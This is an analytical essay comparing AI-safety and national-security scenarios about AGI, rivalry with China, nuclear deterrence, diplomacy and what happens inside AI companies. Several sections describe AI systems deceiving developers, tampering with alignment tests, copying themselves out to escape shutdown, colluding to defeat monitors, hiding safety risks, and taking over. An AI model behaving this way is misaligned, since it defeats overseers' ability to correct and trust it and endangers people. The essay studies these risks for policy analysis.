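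But research also depends on adoption for funding. AI companies buy chips with revenue from customers and money from investors who expect more customers. If firms were slow to find uses for AI, investment could fall, leaving less computing power for experiments. This matters most if the intelligence explosion takes many years, because one lasting a year could run mostly on chips that companies had already bought.

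Superintelligent AIs achieve much faster adoption in *AI 2027*. Alexander's historical example is Willow Run, a bomber factory that the US government asked Ford to build during the Second World War. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber every hour. Ford had almost unlimited money and government support, and could draw on its existing factories and workers. The *AI 2027* team thinks superintelligence could achieve a similar conversion of industry in one year, though Alexander admits he is sceptical.

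Willow Run is good evidence that money and political support can greatly reduce delays, but weaker evidence that a government would give AI systems that support in peacetime. Alexander expects fear of China to be enough to secure it, because a country that delayed for more than a year or so could fall far behind a rival that did not. In his view, then, the speed of adoption depends partly on the rivalry that national-security authors study.

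Slow adoption protects against some dangers much more than others. It would delay most of the military advantage China could gain from AGI, but not Agent-4, which deceives its developers while most of the world is still using older models.

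## Whether the main danger is the AI or a rival state

How much protection slow adoption offers depends on whether the main danger is a rival state or a misaligned AI. Which danger an author puts first depends partly on whether the author sees AI as a tool, an unreliable system or an actor. A tool does what its owner wants, so any harm comes from the owner. An unreliable system makes mistakes or misreads its instructions but has no goals of its own. An actor does have its own goals, and it plans around the people who might stop it.

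| Case | Main cause of harm | What the AI is | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Misaligned AI | An actor | Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4, and Consensus-1 kills everyone in the race ending |
| *AI 2040* | Loss of control, if the plan fails | A possible actor, kept under guard | AIs from different companies monitor one another, and governments offer deals to any that turn out to be misaligned |
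| RAND's eight futures | Usually a rival state | A tool in most futures, an unreliable system in The Corked Bottle, an actor in The AGI Coup | China gains power in two futures and threatens war in a third, while AIs hold power for themselves in only one |
| RAND's crisis exercises | Rogue AI, China, criminals or an accident, depending on the exercise | An actor with no known goal in Robot Insurgency, mostly a tool elsewhere | Agents that no human controls attack the United States, while criminals use FlowGPT for cyberattacks |
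| CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* | A shift of power to China, or a war | Mostly a tool | Governments own, sabotage or steal AGI, and loss of control is one of five ways it could change the balance of power |

If AGI is a tool, a government mostly needs to control who has it, for example by restricting chip exports. If AGI is unreliable, the government needs better tests and people who check the results. These precautions work poorly against an actor such as Agent-4, which behaves well so that its developers will trust it.

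Only one of RAND's eight futures has AIs as independent political actors, so officials who read the whole set will spend most of their time thinking about states. RAND gave the futures no probabilities, so the count doesn't mean that it considers an AI takeover unlikely.

### Why AI-safety authors put misaligned AI first

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the starkest form of the argument in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). They argue that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that superintelligence will probably pursue goals, and that these will probably be the wrong goals. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. One of their examples is the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one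 against the strongest.

If AI completely surpassed humans in military matters, it could defeat the country that built it as easily as it could defeat that country's rivals. Winning the race to build it would then be worth nothing unless the AI was aligned, and rivalry between states would matter mainly because it leaves less time for caution.

A hypothetical example shows how much this conclusion depends on the difficulty of alignment. Suppose the United States can either race to superintelligence or slow down. Slowing down would make its AI more likely to obey but give China a better chance of building superintelligence first.

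| | Race | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the US is first | 90% | 60% |
| Chance that its AI obeys, if alignment is hard | 50% | 80% |
| **Chance of being first with an AI that obeys** | **45%** | **48%** |
| Chance that its AI obeys, if alignment is easy | 95% | 98% |
| **Chance of being first with an AI that obeys** | **86%** | **59%** |

For someone who cares only about beating China, slowing down is slightly better if alignment is hard, and racing is much better if it is easy. Two people who want the same outcome could therefore recommend opposite policies if they disagree about how hard alignment is.

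The claim that a misaligned AI would defeat every state is less certain than the Go example suggests. Go has fixed rules and the players have similar resources, whereas an AI that wanted to overthrow a government would start without an army. Pavel and colleagues found this step difficult to assess. The argument is also about superintelligence, and an AGI about as capable as its human opponents might well lose. The safety authors' case is therefore strongest if superintelligence follows AGI quickly, before people learn to control the weaker systems.

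### What current models show about misalignment

Researchers can already test part of the claim that AI will have the wrong goals. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models as "low". A blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the previous rating was "very low".

Anthropic gives this rating partly because it thinks its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. But if a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

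Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

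An AI that is safe because it is too weak may stop being safe when it improves. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before. If so, a judgement about July's models may not hold for long.

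Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues recount in *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) that several AI models broke through the limits set for them and acted against real systems in July and August 2026. Researchers disagree about what such behaviour means. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that current models show only "bounded misalignment". He says a model may cheat at its task, or ignore common sense to finish it, but does not pretend to work on the task while pursuing something unrelated.

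If Barak is right, developers can use one AI to watch another, because the two have no shared plan to protect. If AIs were schemers like Agent-4, they might cover for each other, and adding monitors would achieve little. Barak points out that models can already make long plans. When an OpenAI model refuted a famous conjecture in geometry, a summary of its reasoning filled 125 pages. He is encouraged that no one has observed scheming in such capable models, but admits that he cannot rule it out in stronger ones.

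Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he first wrote for colleagues at Anthropic, similarly thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, but he is more worried about the future. Cotra (2026), however, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for telling whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. She adds that good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the models to game the tests.

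This evidence supports the view that misaligned AI was not yet the greatest danger in mid-2026. It supports that view much less strongly for 2028, because AI progress removes the best-supported reason for reassurance.

### Why national-security authors put rival states first

Rival states already have armies, spies and a record of using them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a recent example from a joint investigation by *The Insider*, *Der Spiegel* and *Le Monde*. Russia reportedly gave China combat data from Ukraine in exchange for AI capacity, and Ukrainian intelligence says a Russian drone now in use has benefited from the exchange. But no AI has overthrown a government, and researchers dispute nearly every step of the argument that one will.

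The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This makes sense if a misaligned AI is like a weapon that occasionally misfires, since an army may accept some misfires to avoid falling behind. But if a misaligned AI pursues its own goals, moving fast gives it access to the armed forces sooner.

China's intentions for AGI are also harder to know than the fact that it is a rival. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a discussion of this at the US Capitol in September 2025 among about 80 people from government, industry, universities and security institutions. Speakers warned against picturing a symmetrical race to AGI. China's "AI Plus" strategy emphasises using AI in existing sectors such as manufacturing and healthcare. Several speakers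 also thought that competition between companies was driving AI development and that governments were mostly responding to it.

China could still become a serious threat if it built AGI or adopted weaker AI more widely than the United States. But a forecast that it will try to dominate the world with AGI also rests on contested assumptions about its priorities, its technical success and its ability to turn AGI into power.

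The probability of AI takeover can be high even if experts disagree about it. If half of a group of experts put the risk at 20 per cent and the rest put it near zero, an official who trusted both halves equally would estimate it at about 10 per cent, which is very high for an outcome that might kill everyone. The national-security argument supports dealing with familiar threats now more strongly than it supports ignoring unfamiliar ones.

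### What security professionals say

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed security professionals for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Between April and July 2026 they collected answers from 111 people, 87 per cent of whom had worked or still worked for the US government. Respondents chose what they considered the three greatest threats from AI to US national security.

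| Threat | Respondents placing it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Adversaries misusing AI, for example to make biological or cyber weapons | 72% |
| Automated disinformation and manipulation | 51% |
| Security flaws in AI systems | 39% |
| Humans gradually ceding agency to AI | 39% |

This ranking broadly fits the national-security scenarios, since the most common fear is of people using AI as a tool. But the respondents also took loss of control seriously. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, though the middle half of the estimates ranged from 15 to 75 per cent.

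They were much less worried about extinction, which most put below 1 per cent over the next 50 years. About a quarter saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. So most respondents who expect AI to escape human control must also expect humanity to survive. They may have been thinking of agents that escape for a while and do limited damage, whereas in *AI 2027* losing control of superintelligence is usually final. This difference could explain why two people who both put the chance of losing control at 33 per cent might disagree sharply about how that danger compares with the danger from China.

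Some respondents worried most about unreliable systems. They ranked AI that speeds up military decisions beyond human command as the top risk of military AI, and those who answered the nuclear questions feared an accident more than an enemy's deliberate use of AI. Neither danger requires an AI with its own goals, and rivalry between states makes both worse by pressuring commanders to act quickly.

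The survey is not a reliable guide to what American officials in general believe. The institute recruited people through professional networks, and fewer than a third of the 350 it invited took part. People already worried about AI were probably more willing to answer over 70 questions about it. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey and co-hosted the Capitol discussion, so the two sources are not entirely independent. The organization has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

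At the Capitol, speakers treated loss of control as one security risk among several. Some warned that AI systems trained to achieve goals in a competitive environment might deceive people or avoid shutdown if that helped them. The Federation of American Scientists proposed a government hub for advanced AI risk, partly modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center, that would combine intelligence with emergency planning. A year later, METR's president testified at a Senate homeland-security subcommittee hearing titled "Rogue AI" (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Security institutions had taken up loss of control, although the hearing followed real incidents rather than evidence of an attempted takeover.

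### When several AIs compete

The two dangers are harder to separate in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which the AI Futures Project published in January 2026. In its scenario, several powerful AIs and several rival states use one another.

In this scenario, three American companies are within a month of one another in AI development at the start of 2027. NeuroMorph's AI rewrites a hospital's medication software to make it faster and removes a safety check, and four patients die. The AI had identified the risk of overdose but did not report it, because its training had rewarded speed. Elaris Labs's model, Elara-3, happens to be aligned. OpenBrain's Agent-4 is as misaligned as in *AI 2027*, but here it prepares in case OpenBrain shuts it down.

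Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, then forms an alliance with DeepCent's misaligned model. The US government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other's alignment. Agent-4 tampers with the evidence, and although the results are ambiguous, the President orders it shut down. DeepCent decides to freeze its copies of Agent-4 too, but before it finishes, Agent-4 secretly sends itself to computers around the world. Agent-4 then publishes its own weights and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, saying the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance.

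The United States offers 15 per cent of its AI computing power to governments that accept inspections. More than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and begin running Agent-4. In December an Iranian drone swarm attacks an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues.

The misaligned AIs still put their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent, so they make a deal with Elara-3 instead. The deal gives them three-quarters of outer space and leaves the rest to the United States and its allies. A public arms-control treaty hides the deal and shuts down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power for several months.

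In this scenario, misaligned AIs are better than top human experts in many fields, but they do not automatically defeat every state. The United States has more computing power and an AI on its side. Rivalry between states reduces the time for caution, and it also greatly helps Agent-4. Governments shelter Agent-4 because they fear that the United States will leave them behind, which gives it more places to run and more weapons to control. The AI also encourages the conflict with Iran, but someone who studied only the Iranian attack would miss this and see only a hostile state.

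Having more companies makes it more likely that at least one AI is aligned, and also that at least one is not. If each of three companies independently had a 30 per cent chance of aligning its AI, there would be a 66 per cent chance of at least one aligned AI and a 97 per cent chance of at least one misaligned AI. But the companies use similar methods, so they would probably tend to succeed or fail together.

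The scenario's lead author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, which partly explains Elara-3. Kokotajlo finds the scenario a bit too fast and too optimistic, but says similar events happen quite often in the team's war games. He also concedes that Agent-4 gives up too easily in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

### Barak's "hot mess"

Barak considers *AI 2027* much more realistic than stories in which a single AI suddenly becomes powerful enough to escape and take over, but he doesn't think misalignment is the most likely cause of disaster. He describes five kinds of bad outcome: catastrophic misuse, loss of control, concentration of power in a few people, a shift of power towards authoritarian states, and a "hot mess" with no single cause. He guesses that if AGI goes badly, it will be in this last way, and compares it to the First World War, which no country intended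 to become a four-year global conflict.

A hot mess is likely partly by definition, because almost any disaster has several causes. *AI 2027*, for example, combines a misaligned AI, a hurried company and a foreign rival, so someone could reasonably put its race ending in this category. Barak's guess is therefore hard to test, but his list is useful because it shows that a precaution against one danger can increase another. Restricting the best models to a few trusted users makes it harder for terrorists to obtain them, but also concentrates power in those users.

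In Barak's own example, people blame AI for job losses and turn against it, and data-centre construction slows. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but limited attack. The US government panics and stops the general release of new models, reserving them for national security and research inside the companies. China hears rumours about what these secret models can do and begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead, and is tempted to strike first.

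## War, deterrence and diplomacy in the AI-safety scenarios

Barak's story stops with one side tempted to strike first, which seems to assume that a lead in AI would decide the war that followed. Critics often say that the AI-safety scenarios move too quickly from better AI to military dominance and treat the world as a two-player race. Pruet and colleagues, for example, group *AI 2027* with Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* as works about how even a small lead could give a country a decisive advantage.

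In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander compares a lead in AI to a nuclear monopoly. If America has nuclear weapons and is willing to use them, he writes, it automatically wins every conflict with a Russia that has none, so a Russia that expects to be in that position next year must surrender or try something desperate. The comparison gives critics some of their best evidence, because the United States did have a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union neither surrendered nor tried something desperate. It tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb with the help of spies.

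### What the scenarios say about war

*AI 2027* contains more military planning than this charge suggests. In mid-2026, members of the Chinese Communist Party discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to remove the West's advantage in chips. Hawks in Beijing urge action again in August 2027, when the Taiwanese company TSMC still makes more than 80 per cent of America's AI chips. In the slowdown ending, China considers going to war that December if it cannot get a mutual slowdown, but it never attacks.

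In *AI 2027*, American defence officials wonder in August 2027 whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent blind and defenceless against cyberattacks. In the race ending, the United States and China both build new missile interceptors, and new missiles that are harder to intercept, but neither uses them. Agent-5 holds back from an open coup partly because humans still have nuclear weapons and might be able to stop it permanently.

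Sabotage achieves less than the American government hopes. The first cyberattacks on DeepCent fail. Later ones slow its research by about 25 per cent, then by 40 per cent as American AI improves. Much of the slowdown comes from the precautions DeepCent has to take, such as repeatedly checking its training data for tampering.

US allies have little influence. OpenBrain has promised to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only public releases as deployment, so the institute does not see Agent-3. The United States later gives its closest intelligence partners limited access, to build goodwill in case of a conflict. In October, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them, but ten people in the United States make the decision about Agent-4.

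The first half of the charge is therefore only partly fair. No country in *AI 2027* wins a war because it has better AI, but the American government makes most of its decisions believing that a country could. The second half is mostly fair, because other countries protest, spy or receive favours without changing the outcome.

A war over Taiwan might also start for reasons unrelated to AI. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that the war could come before advanced AI does, citing China's specialised invasion barges and its landing exercises with civilian ferries. Such a war could cut off most of the chips OpenBrain depends on for its progress and change the plot of *AI 2027* more than any decision its characters make.

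### Limited wars and the will to fight

The United States fought in Afghanistan for twenty years with far better technology than the Taliban, and the Taliban won. Most wars are limited, in that a government fights for something less than its own survival and gives up when the goal no longer seems worth the lives and money. AI might reduce those losses by replacing soldiers with robots, but voters would still have to decide how much they care about a distant country.

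The political scientist James Fearon makes a related argument about nuclear powers. His paper is one of five on the AGI race that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and published in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Fearon compares a war between major powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the bigger, stronger or more skilful side usually wins. A serious conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

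Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion, and America's thousands of extra warheads have not helped Washington stop North Korea's weapons programme. If AGI made the American economy ten times larger, his reasoning would still apply.

The best reply is that the conflict in *AI 2027* isn't limited, because the Chinese leadership believes the United States will soon be able to overthrow it and so cares about the outcome as much as any government can. But this also makes American strategy look worse. When the President chooses "We win, they lose" in the slowdown ending, he reasons that China may not go to war, and that if it does, he can probably make a deal before the war becomes nuclear. In Fearon's auction, a government fighting for its survival bids very high, so the President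 might have to make large concessions to get that deal.

### Nuclear retaliation against a cleverer opponent

To avoid nuclear retaliation, a country would need to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike or have an almost perfect defence against those that survived. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to make either possible, because thousands of uncertain steps would all have to succeed in an operation that nobody could test beforehand.

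The arithmetic supports him. If an attacker must destroy 200 separate targets and has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the probability of destroying all 200 is only 13 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent per target, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one survives.

The defender can also make the problem harder without AGI. It can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, build decoys, and choose routes by coin toss, which no intelligence can predict without information it cannot get. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a perfect first strike may be beyond any computer. Missile defence also can't stop a bomb that arrives by other means. Russia, worried about American defences, has already worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances.

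Fearon's argument is convincing when one state tries to disarm another, but much less so when a misaligned AI does, because he assumes that the people who control the weapons remain loyal and independent. He considers an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's commanders and says he is "not sure what could be done". He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own behalf.

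In the race ending of AI 2027, the AIs never have to defeat American or Chinese nuclear forces. They become trusted advisers to both governments, take over much of their military planning and then negotiate the peace. By the time Consensus-1, their jointly designed successor, attacks, no functioning government is left to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence also requires an opponent with something to lose, and an AI with copies in many places might not fear the destruction of any particular city.

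### Striking first, and wars nobody chose

Nuclear deterrence could fail if leaders expected AGI to defeat it, even if AGI could not do so. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. He focuses on preventive attacks, in which a state tries to stop a rival's progress while it still can.

Mueller describes three ways to discourage such an attack. A country can protect its AI industry so well that attacking it looks futile, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival that the present situation is tolerable. These methods can conflict, since a country cannot make its data centres both as safe as possible and vulnerable enough to reassure a rival. Threatening to retaliate works badly if the attacker expects to remain unidentified, which is much more likely with sabotage than with missiles.

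AI 2040 relies heavily on the third method by making new data centres easy for a rival to destroy. Mueller mentions deliberate vulnerability as an option but doubts that it would be simple for the United States, whose AI industry is large, has many backups and belongs mostly to private companies. He also thinks a country is reassured only if it could do enough damage to deter later misbehaviour, which is possible with a few nuclear warheads but might not be possible by destroying a few data centres.

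Miles Brundage is more worried than Mueller about events moving too fast. He points out that the Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and new ideas about deterrence, whereas the position in AI can change within weeks or months. Brundage also describes a "flash war", named after the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated weapons respond to each other faster than people can intervene. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. That evidence comes from wars in which humans had time to decide, so it is less reassuring about armed forces that have removed humans from some decisions, as both countries do in the race ending.

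*AI 2027* has no flash war or preventive strike, but it may affect the chance of either. 80,000 Hours reports that millions of people have read the scenario, including US Vice President Vance. Mueller advises the country that leads the race not to oversell what AGI could do in a war, since this frightens its rivals. A widely read story in which a lead of a few months appears decisive may frighten rivals in the same way, even though it was written as a warning.

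### From a design to a working weapon

An AI can design a weapon in days, but someone still has to build it. In Fearon's example, an AGI has a brilliant idea for drone swarms. Carrying it out requires factories and production methods, then thousands of decisions by military organisations whose members want different things. Mueller expects armed forces to take more than a few years to adopt AGI widely after it arrives.

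This resembles Stokes's argument about turning AGI into power, and *AI 2027* responds to it. American factories make about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of the factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by then and can easily afford them. AI systems also direct the workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses, which removes much of the delay from training them. *AI 2027* still treats physical equipment as the bottleneck, and the military build-up in the race ending lasts until 2029.

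Faster factories would not solve the problem of testing a first strike. A robot can practise walking in a simulation because the laws of physics are the same everywhere, but a simulation of a first strike has to include the enemy's secret procedures, hidden weapons and likely mistakes, which the attacker doesn't fully know. A navy could build ten thousand drones without a defect and still not know whether they would find every submarine during an attack.

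### A century of submarine detection in ten years

An example from Pruet and colleagues shows how these objections fit together. In it, AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times as fast between 2030 and 2040. Submarines matter because they let a country retaliate even after it has lost its land-based missiles and bombers.

First, the attacker would have to turn the science into equipment. *AI 2027* suggests using undersea drones, perhaps a few thousand, to find and follow enemy submarines and then attack them all at once. If 3,000 drones were spread evenly over the world's oceans, each would have to search an area almost as big as England. It would be much easier to wait outside the enemy's ports and follow each submarine as it left.

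The defender would soon notice drones outside its ports. It could sweep the approaches, send out decoys that sound like submarines and use AI to hunt the drones. Research on hiding submarines would presumably speed up along with research on finding them. But the attacker can replace its cheap drones every year, while the defender has to keep using its existing submarines, so the attacker might gain an advantage for a while.

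Then the drones would have to destroy every submarine at sea at nearly the same time. The table shows the chance that at least one submarine survives, assuming for simplicity that each one's survival is independent of the others'.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | At least one survives, if 8 are at sea | It survives, if only 1 is at sea |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 50% |
| 90% | 57% | 10% |
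| 95% | 34% | 5% |
| 99% | 8% | 1% |

A single surviving submarine could destroy many cities, so even the 8 per cent in the bottom row would be a terrible gamble. The submarines' chances would not really be independent, because one breakthrough could expose them all or one software fault could save them all. The attacker could not be sure beforehand which would happen, which makes its problem worse in one respect.

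A large nuclear power would also have land-based missiles and bombers. Fearon relays a suggestion that countries could move their submarines to large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine-hunters could not follow. Britain would be much more vulnerable, because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines and it normally keeps only one or two at sea. An argument limited to the United States and China would therefore leave out the country with the most exposed deterrent.

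Tenfold faster research would therefore probably not allow either superpower to disarm the other by 2040, but it could make both much more nervous. A government that no longer trusted its submarines might put its land-based missiles on higher alert or program them to need no further orders after launch. Fearon acknowledges that these measures would be dangerous. In a crisis, each side might fear that the other was about to strike, and would have less time to find out whether this was true.

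### Defenders also get better AI

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the scenario lets the leading AI become vastly more capable while everyone else's defences hardly improve. In the race ending, humanity has cures for most diseases by 2029, yet a dozen engineered viruses kill nearly everyone in 2030. Buterin argues that people with such advanced medicine should also have much better air filtering and ways to detect new pathogens early. He adds that they could have their own AI assistants to protect them from hacking and manipulation.

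He is right that *AI 2027* says little about these defences. Fearon likewise guesses that AGI would favour defenders in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and weapons could find and hit them. AI-enabled hacking might also discourage attacks slightly, since a general who suspects that the enemy has hacked his networks cannot be confident that a complicated operation will work. *AI 2027* forecasts that AI will eventually favour defence in cybersecurity.

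Buterin's argument runs into difficulty because Consensus-1 runs the defences as well as the attack. If one AI designs the vaccines, operates the pathogen detectors and advises the health ministry, better medical technology gives people little protection from that AI. The argument works best when there are many independent AI systems of similar ability, and *AI 2027* describes nearly the opposite.

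Relying on defenders to catch up may also be a bad idea in biology. Safer-3 reports that it could design a "mirror life" organism, built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, which would probably destroy the biosphere. A defence would have to be in place everywhere before the first release. Fearon, who is fairly relaxed about AGI and conventional war, worries most about individuals and small groups getting access to biological weapons.

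Buterin's objection is therefore a good reason to build defences early and to keep any one company from controlling them. AI 2040 partly does this by spreading advanced AI among dozens of companies, whose systems monitor one another.

### Countries outside the race

Other countries have more power than *AI 2027* gives them. Brundage notes that American companies such as Nvidia depend on TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and the Dutch firm ASML to produce most advanced AI chips. A Dutch or South Korean government frightened by Agent-4 could go beyond holding a summit and threaten to stop exports.

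The best defence of the scenario's two-player assumption is its fast takeoff, which is itself an assumption. When the public learns about Agent-4 in October 2027, American companies already own about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and humans lose control only two or three months later. An export ban at that point would mostly affect chips that OpenBrain had not yet received. If takeoff lasted five years instead, the same ban could be decisive.

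This defence does not work for AI 2040, because its story spans more than a decade. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A treats Taiwan and other third parties as side issues when they are part of the problem. This seems largely right. A deal that tracks every new chip needs the cooperation of the places that make the chips, and China might ask for concessions over Taiwan in return for signing.

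The peaceful end of the slowdown branch has a similar weakness. Other countries, presumably including Russia with its thousands of nuclear warheads, join a world government under obvious American control. By Fearon's reasoning, Russia could refuse. It might still join if the Americans offered it enough wealth and safety, but then America would have used its lead in AI to persuade Russia, not to force it.

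### Diplomacy in 2026

Diplomats in *AI 2027* consider a complete pause, a single international research project and a regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but choose none of them because neither government is convinced that it could catch the other cheating. Their doubt is plausible because, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain, military and civilian AI are almost indistinguishable, so inspectors would have to look closely enough to learn the other side's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it distinct hardware.

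Brundage is more optimistic about inspections because advanced chips are scarce and easy to count. Countries could account for what most of these chips were doing and gradually reduce the "dark compute", the computing power whose use remained unexplained. But he warns that past arms-control agreements took years of research and negotiation.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps doubts that slowing down is desirable. She thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, when governments are unsure what their rivals have, and she would shorten it through faster and more open development. Her argument depends on governments being able to observe each other's progress through published tests and other signs. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment suggest that faster progress has so far come with more secrecy.

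Actual diplomacy in 2026 was far less ambitious than any of these proposals. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May. This was useful because Plan A requires both governments to take the subject seriously, but discussion alone does not limit AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had made another modest step by agreeing that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, without inspections to enforce the agreement.

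On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

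Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Such oversight would be closer to what Plan A requires, but Guterres cannot make the United States or China accept the framework.

A verified limit on AI would need a ceiling that both governments accepted, an honest count of their chips, inspectors who could check it and a penalty for cheating. The Paris Call contains none of these, and the UN appeal only calls for something that might contain them. The technology is not ready either. Friedman points out that the AI 2040 team itself rates work on physical inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or behind schedule. Plan A nevertheless goes from early prototypes to worldwide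 enforcement in about three years.

None of this makes Plan A impossible. Its scenario depends on an election dominated by AI, not on the diplomacy of 2026. Governments can also move quickly after a crisis. Brundage recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. But the hotline needed little more than a cable and two willing governments, while Plan A needs equipment that engineers would have to start developing before a crisis.

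## AI companies' inner workings in the national-security scenarios

The national-security scenarios neglect the companies that build AI, much as the AI-safety scenarios neglect most of the world's governments. They usually describe "the United States" or "a US company" as having AGI and skip what happens inside the company. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, for example, Stokes asks what "the state with AGI" would have to do to gain power from it. But private companies lead AI development in the United States, so a company's staff will probably be the first to use an American AGI, test it and decide whom to tell about it.

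### What these scenarios leave out

| Inside the company | Why it could change the outcome | What happens in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models before release | Outsiders judge the company by an older model | OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself and uses it to build Agent-3 |
| Staff who disagree | They can warn outsiders, refuse to work or leave | A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo |
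| Safety tests that fail | The company can stop, retrain the model or carry on | Ambiguous results lead to the committee's vote on Agent-4 |
| Pressure to ship | The company spends less time on testing | OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini after its competitors release new models |
| Security of model weights | A lead shrinks if a rival steals the model | China steals Agent-2 |
| Who can give the AI orders | Whoever gives the orders has the power that other scenarios credit to the state | A committee of executives and officials controls the AI in one ending, and nobody does in the other |

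Internal use matters partly because AI is improving so fast. METR found that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a company kept its best model in-house for six months, its public models would handle tasks only about a third as long as the internal model could. Officials who knew only the public models would underestimate their own country's position. Beijing might underestimate it too, or hear rumours and overestimate it. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China acts out of fear of an American lead, so those rumours could influence it more than any model on sale.

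Even if the government built AGI itself, there would still be a question of who gives the orders. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a forecasting workshop that considered a US government project building the first very advanced AI. Participants put a 46 per cent chance on the military or an intelligence agency controlling it, rather than a civilian agency such as the Department of Energy. The National Security Agency and the Department of Energy would probably use an AGI for different purposes, but in RAND's grid either case would be an American AGI.

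### Company decisions in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's security is too weak to stop China from stealing Agent-2, and the theft affects the vote on Agent-4 eight months later. The scenario rates security on RAND's scale for protecting model weights. OpenBrain starts at level 2, which stops only low-priority attacks by capable hackers, and reaches level 3 by mid-2026. Level 3 is meant to stop insiders and the best criminal groups, but keeping out a determined state takes level 4 or 5. By October 2027, DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, which is the main argument against freezing Agent-4.

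A single employee's leak may matter as much as the theft. OpenBrain removes AI-safety sympathisers in May, but the memo still leaks in October, and the public backlash helps push the White House into setting up the Oversight Committee. If OpenBrain had been more thorough in May, its executives, who were already reluctant to stop, might have decided what to do about Agent-4 on their own.

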